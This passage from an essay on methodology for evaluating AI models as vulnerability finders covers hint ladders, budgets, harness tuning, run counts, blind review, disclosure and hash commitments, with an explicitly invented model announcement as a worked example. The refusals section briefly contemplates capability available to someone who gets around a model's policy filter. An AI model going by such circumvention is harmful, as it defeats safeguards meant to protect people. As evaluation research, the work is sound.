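These results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores and included a deliberately bare harness that never retried a failed tool call. Liu and Han compared three finished products and a much wider range of models. A bare harness can make a model perform much worse, while the difference between two mature harnesses may be hard to detect. A bug-finding test should therefore include one bare harness and one mature one, and rerun every combination of model and harness unchanged.

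### A ladder of hints

Each model should then face the same bug with increasing amounts of help:

1. The whole codebase, with no hint.
2. The right file.
3. The right function.
4. The function and the type of bug.
5. The function and an account of how the bug arises.

The testers should write every hint before the first run and use the same wording for all the models. At each level from the file upwards, they should also test the models on the patched code, with a prompt that doesn't reveal whether there is a bug. The useful number is the difference between how often a model reports the bug in the faulty code and in the patched code. A model with rates of 90% and 80% has a difference of 10 points. One with rates of 50% and 0% has a difference of 50 points and is much more useful, although it finds the bug less often.

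Searching a whole codebase hundreds of times may cost too much. A cheaper way to estimate how often a full search finds the bug is to multiply how often the system opens the right file by how often the model finds the bug in that file. A few full searches would show whether the estimate is roughly right.

### Equal tokens, money or time

If every model gets the same number of tokens, price changes don't affect the comparison. However, companies divide text into tokens differently, and a small model uses much less computing per token. The harness also affects how many tokens a task uses. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sent about 800. Yet with one DeepSeek model, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens overall, because the model took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code.

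Comparing at equal spending is closer to the choice that defenders and attackers face. But prices change and include discounts for repeated text, and a model on the tester's own computer has no list price. Comparing at equal time matters when defenders are racing to fix something, although the time taken depends on how busy the model provider's servers are and how many runs happen at once.

Money is probably the best main measure for a claim about a system, and tokens for comparing models within one harness. Testers should record all three in any case. They should also record what each run actually used, because runs with the same limit can use very different amounts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between budget use and score across 312 runs of coding agents, with the agent and model held fixed. That doesn't prove that using more of the budget raised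 the scores, since a run that is going well may continue for longer.

A test can cover a range of token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting success as a curve that shows, for each budget *t*, the share of runs that succeeded within *t* tokens. One set of runs with a high token limit is enough to draw the whole curve.

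Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, did this with dollars on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges when they counted only solutions costing up to $0.80, and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% with the $2.10 limit. The agents didn't know their cost limits, which makes the calculation fairer, because an agent that knew it had only 80 cents might have worked differently.

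Model rankings can also reverse as the token budget grows. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the best of four models changed with the budget on all three benchmarks. A failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task if its success rate is still rising at the budget limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that success rates were still rising for all ten models they examined on 71 hacking challenges, even with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget.

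McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit many answers and, in the hacking tests, told them whether they had succeeded. A crash oracle gives a bug finder the same feedback in real use. For bugs without such a check, the curve has to show false reports alongside successes, or a model could score better by guessing.

### The elicitation problem

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompts, tools and other changes to the harness. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. So which harness should a fair comparison use?

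One option is to run every model in the same harness. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs 14 models with identical code and no model-specific prompts or retry rules. It argues that a score from a commercial harness partly reflects that company's engineering, and that nobody can reproduce the score after the next update. It also counts how often the harness rejects each model's tool calls, to check for one kind of bias towards particular models.

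Treating models identically can still favour one of them. In Liu and Han's tests on 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably in part because OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the length limit. Counting rejected tool calls would not have revealed this problem. But OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. Training can create a similar bias. *DCAS* (2026) reports that every fine-tuned model in its study did worse in at least one harness other than the one used in its training.

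The other answer is to tune the harness for each model. METR (2024), a group that tests AI models, advised evaluators to use the harness version that gets the best results. It also distinguished "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from real limits on the model's abilities. GPT-5.4-nano's malformed lists are an example of a spurious failure, since AISLE used ordinary software to fix them. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, includes elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators.

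Tuning is clearly better for estimating danger, because an attacker would also tune. But it creates a problem for comparing models, because the result then depends on the skill and patience of whoever did the tuning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that when each team tests a different model in its own best harness, nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. A company will usually know its own model best and spend the longest tuning it.

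Testers can report results from both before and after tuning. They first run every model in one published harness without changes. They then give the people tuning each model the same hours, money and practice bugs, none of which appear in the final test. If one model leads both before and after tuning, its lead probably doesn't depend on a lucky match with the harness. If the lead disappears after tuning, it came mostly from that match.

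A report should count refusals separately. On Cybench, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, so they scored 0% and 9.4%. Kassianik and colleagues count these refusals as failures but say that Fable's zero reflects its policy filter and isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability. The zero is the right figure for a customer with the same access, but it would be badly misleading as an estimate of what the model could do for someone who got around the filter.

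### How many runs are enough?

Small samples are compatible with a wide range of success rates. An exact 95% interval excludes a rate if, at that rate, a result at least as extreme as the observed one in the same direction would occur less than 2.5% of the time. For three successes in three runs, the lower end of the interval is 29%, the rate *p* for which p³ = 0.025.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
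|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |
| 0 of 8 | 0% to 37% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |

The confidence intervals for 3 of 3 and 2 of 3 successes overlap almost completely, so most of the rankings in AISLE's three-run tests could be luck. Eight runs, as in Semgrep's tests, can separate a model that always succeeds from one that never does, but not much else. A tester needs about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 50% and 80%.

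Running eight models once each provides less evidence about any particular model than running one model eight times. If five of the eight models succeed, all eight might have a success rate of about 60%, or five might always succeed and three never. One success in one run is consistent with any rate above 2.5%. Five successes in eight runs of one model would put its rate between 24% and 91%, which is narrower but still wide. The eight models may also share training data and a leading prompt, so eight successes could have a single cause.

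Repeated runs on the same bug also can't replace more bugs. Suppose a model has five runs on each of 20 bugs. If the outcomes for the same bug have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs give only as much information about the average success rate as

100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33

independent runs on different bugs. The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each bug first and then calculate the interval from the 20 averages.

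Liu and Han calculated that with 45 tasks they would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time, and that with 445 tasks they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Most bug-finding tests have far fewer than 445 bugs, so they can reliably detect only large differences. Testers should also fix the number of runs in advance, because if they stop as soon as the favoured model succeeds, they will overestimate its success rate.

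### Blind confirmation

A crash oracle can confirm a report of a memory error, whichever model wrote it. If there is no patched version to compare with yet, somebody has to check that the crash comes from the reported bug.

Other bugs need human reviewers, who shouldn't know which model, harness or hint produced each report. Models have recognisable writing styles, so the testers should first put all reports into one format. They should also mix in reports from runs on patched code. If reviewers accept many of those, their other approvals deserve less trust.

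A language model is a weaker substitute. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a bug report may bias the model judging it, and has an agent build and run a proof of concept where possible. Maintainers should make the final decision on whether a bug is a vulnerability, but testers should remove duplicates and obvious mistakes before sending them anything, because maintainers are busy and most haven't agreed to grade an experiment.

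### What to disclose

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting and training cut-off |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, stopping rules and any changes during the test |
| Hints | Exact wording, who wrote them and whether that person knew the bug |
| File selection | Who or what chose the files, by what rule, and what was left out |
| Runs | Number planned and completed, with every outcome, including refusals |
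| False reports | Number, how reviewers identified them and at what stage |
| Human work | Hours spent on set-up, tuning, guidance and checking |
| Cost | Tokens, money and time for all runs, including failures |
| Commercial interests | What the testers sell, who paid and who provided access |

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar "Harness Card" that also covers how the harness shortens long conversations, handles errors and asks for human approval. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) would add a record of any changes the harness makes to itself during a run.

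Current practice falls well short of this. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models in security and found at least one of nine common flaws in every paper. One of the flaws is failing to identify the exact model, as in the FreeBSD credit lines that mention only "Claude". *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found many omissions in those papers but no false statements. It suggests that the harness should record the details automatically, which seems more likely to work than asking reviewers to notice what is missing.

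Automatic records won't capture human work, which can be the largest cost. If checking 40 of Fort's kernel findings had taken an expert one hour each at $100 an hour, it would have cost $4,000, more than 40 times as much as his model calls. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures also exclude analysts' review time.

### Bugs that can't be published yet

Testers should withhold the bug's location, the proof of concept, any exploit steps and the hints that describe the bug until users have had time to install a fix. They may have to withhold the project's name too, as Galea Curmi and Wilde did. They can still publish the success rates, false reports and costs. They should also be careful about publishing raw logs of failed runs, because the logs may describe real bugs that nobody has noticed, as Heelan's did.

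A hash commitment lets testers prove later what they had written by a given date. A cryptographic hash function turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that gives the same string. Testers publish the string right away and the document once the bug is fixed, so anyone can check that the two match. Fort published a 56-character hash of AISLE's report on its 26-year-old FreeBSD bug, following what he describes as Anthropic's practice. He added that the report might change during FreeBSD's investigation. AISLE will need to keep the original version, because a revised one won't match the hash.

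The method has several weaknesses:

- **Guessing.** If the document contains only a file name and line number, an attacker can hash all 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel and look for a match, which takes a computer very little time. Adding a long random string to the document prevents this.
- **Selective release.** A company could publish 1,000 hashes and later release only the 50 documents that proved right. It should say in advance how many reports it has committed to and account for all of them by a stated date.
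- **False content.** A hash doesn't show that the bug is real, or that the model named in the document found it.

An independent coordinator or the maintainers can help with the last weakness by examining the reports and logs privately. Testers can also commit to their plan, hints and scoring rules before the first run, so that they can't quietly change the test after seeing the results.

### An invented announcement

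Suppose a company announces that its new model, Lantern, "autonomously discovered nine unknown vulnerabilities in a popular mail server, including a 19-year-old flaw that no earlier model could find". When asked, the company adds that it ran 400 searches of the whole codebase at $18 each and sent 60 reports to the maintainers, who confirmed nine and rejected the rest. Two of the 400 runs found the old flaw. Candle, the company's previous model, missed it in all three of its runs.

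If the prompts contained no hints, the nine confirmations show that Lantern can find such bugs in this harness. The model calls cost $7,200, or $800 per confirmed vulnerability. If the company's experts spent two hours on each report at $100 an hour, the total rises to $19,200, or about $2,130 per vulnerability.

The claim about earlier models has almost no support. Lantern found the old flaw in 0.5% of its runs, so an equally good model given three runs would miss it in all three 98.5% of the time. At that rate, Candle would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. Starting both models from the right file and running them 20 times in each of two harnesses would take fewer runs.

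| Model and harness | Reports the flaw in the faulty file | Reports it in the patched file |
|---|---|---|
| Candle, simple harness | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Lantern, simple harness | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Candle, rich harness | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Lantern, rich harness | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Lantern is clearly better in the simple harness. The 95% intervals for the success rate are 36% to 81% for Lantern and 0.1% to 25% for Candle, whose only success may be a false alarm. The rich harness raises Candle to 9 successes in 20 runs, with an interval of 23% to 68%, and barely changes Lantern's result. If a Candle run costs a third as much as a Lantern run, three independent Candle runs in the rich harness would find the flaw 83% of the time, against 65% for one Lantern run at the same price.

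So Lantern isn't necessary for recognising this flaw when a model is given the right file. Lantern might still be better at choosing the file, if the harness leaves that choice to the model. To find out, the company could have both models rank all the files and compare how high each ranks the faulty file. It would also have to repeat the test on the other eight bugs, and on bugs that Lantern didn't find, before saying which model is better in general.

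A fair announcement would be less exciting: "In 400 runs without hints, Lantern and our simple harness found nine vulnerabilities that the maintainers confirmed. The runs cost $7,200, our staff spent 120 hours checking reports, and the maintainers rejected 51 of the reports. We sell both Lantern and our previous model, which also recognised the oldest flaw in 9 of 20 runs when given the right file and a better harness."
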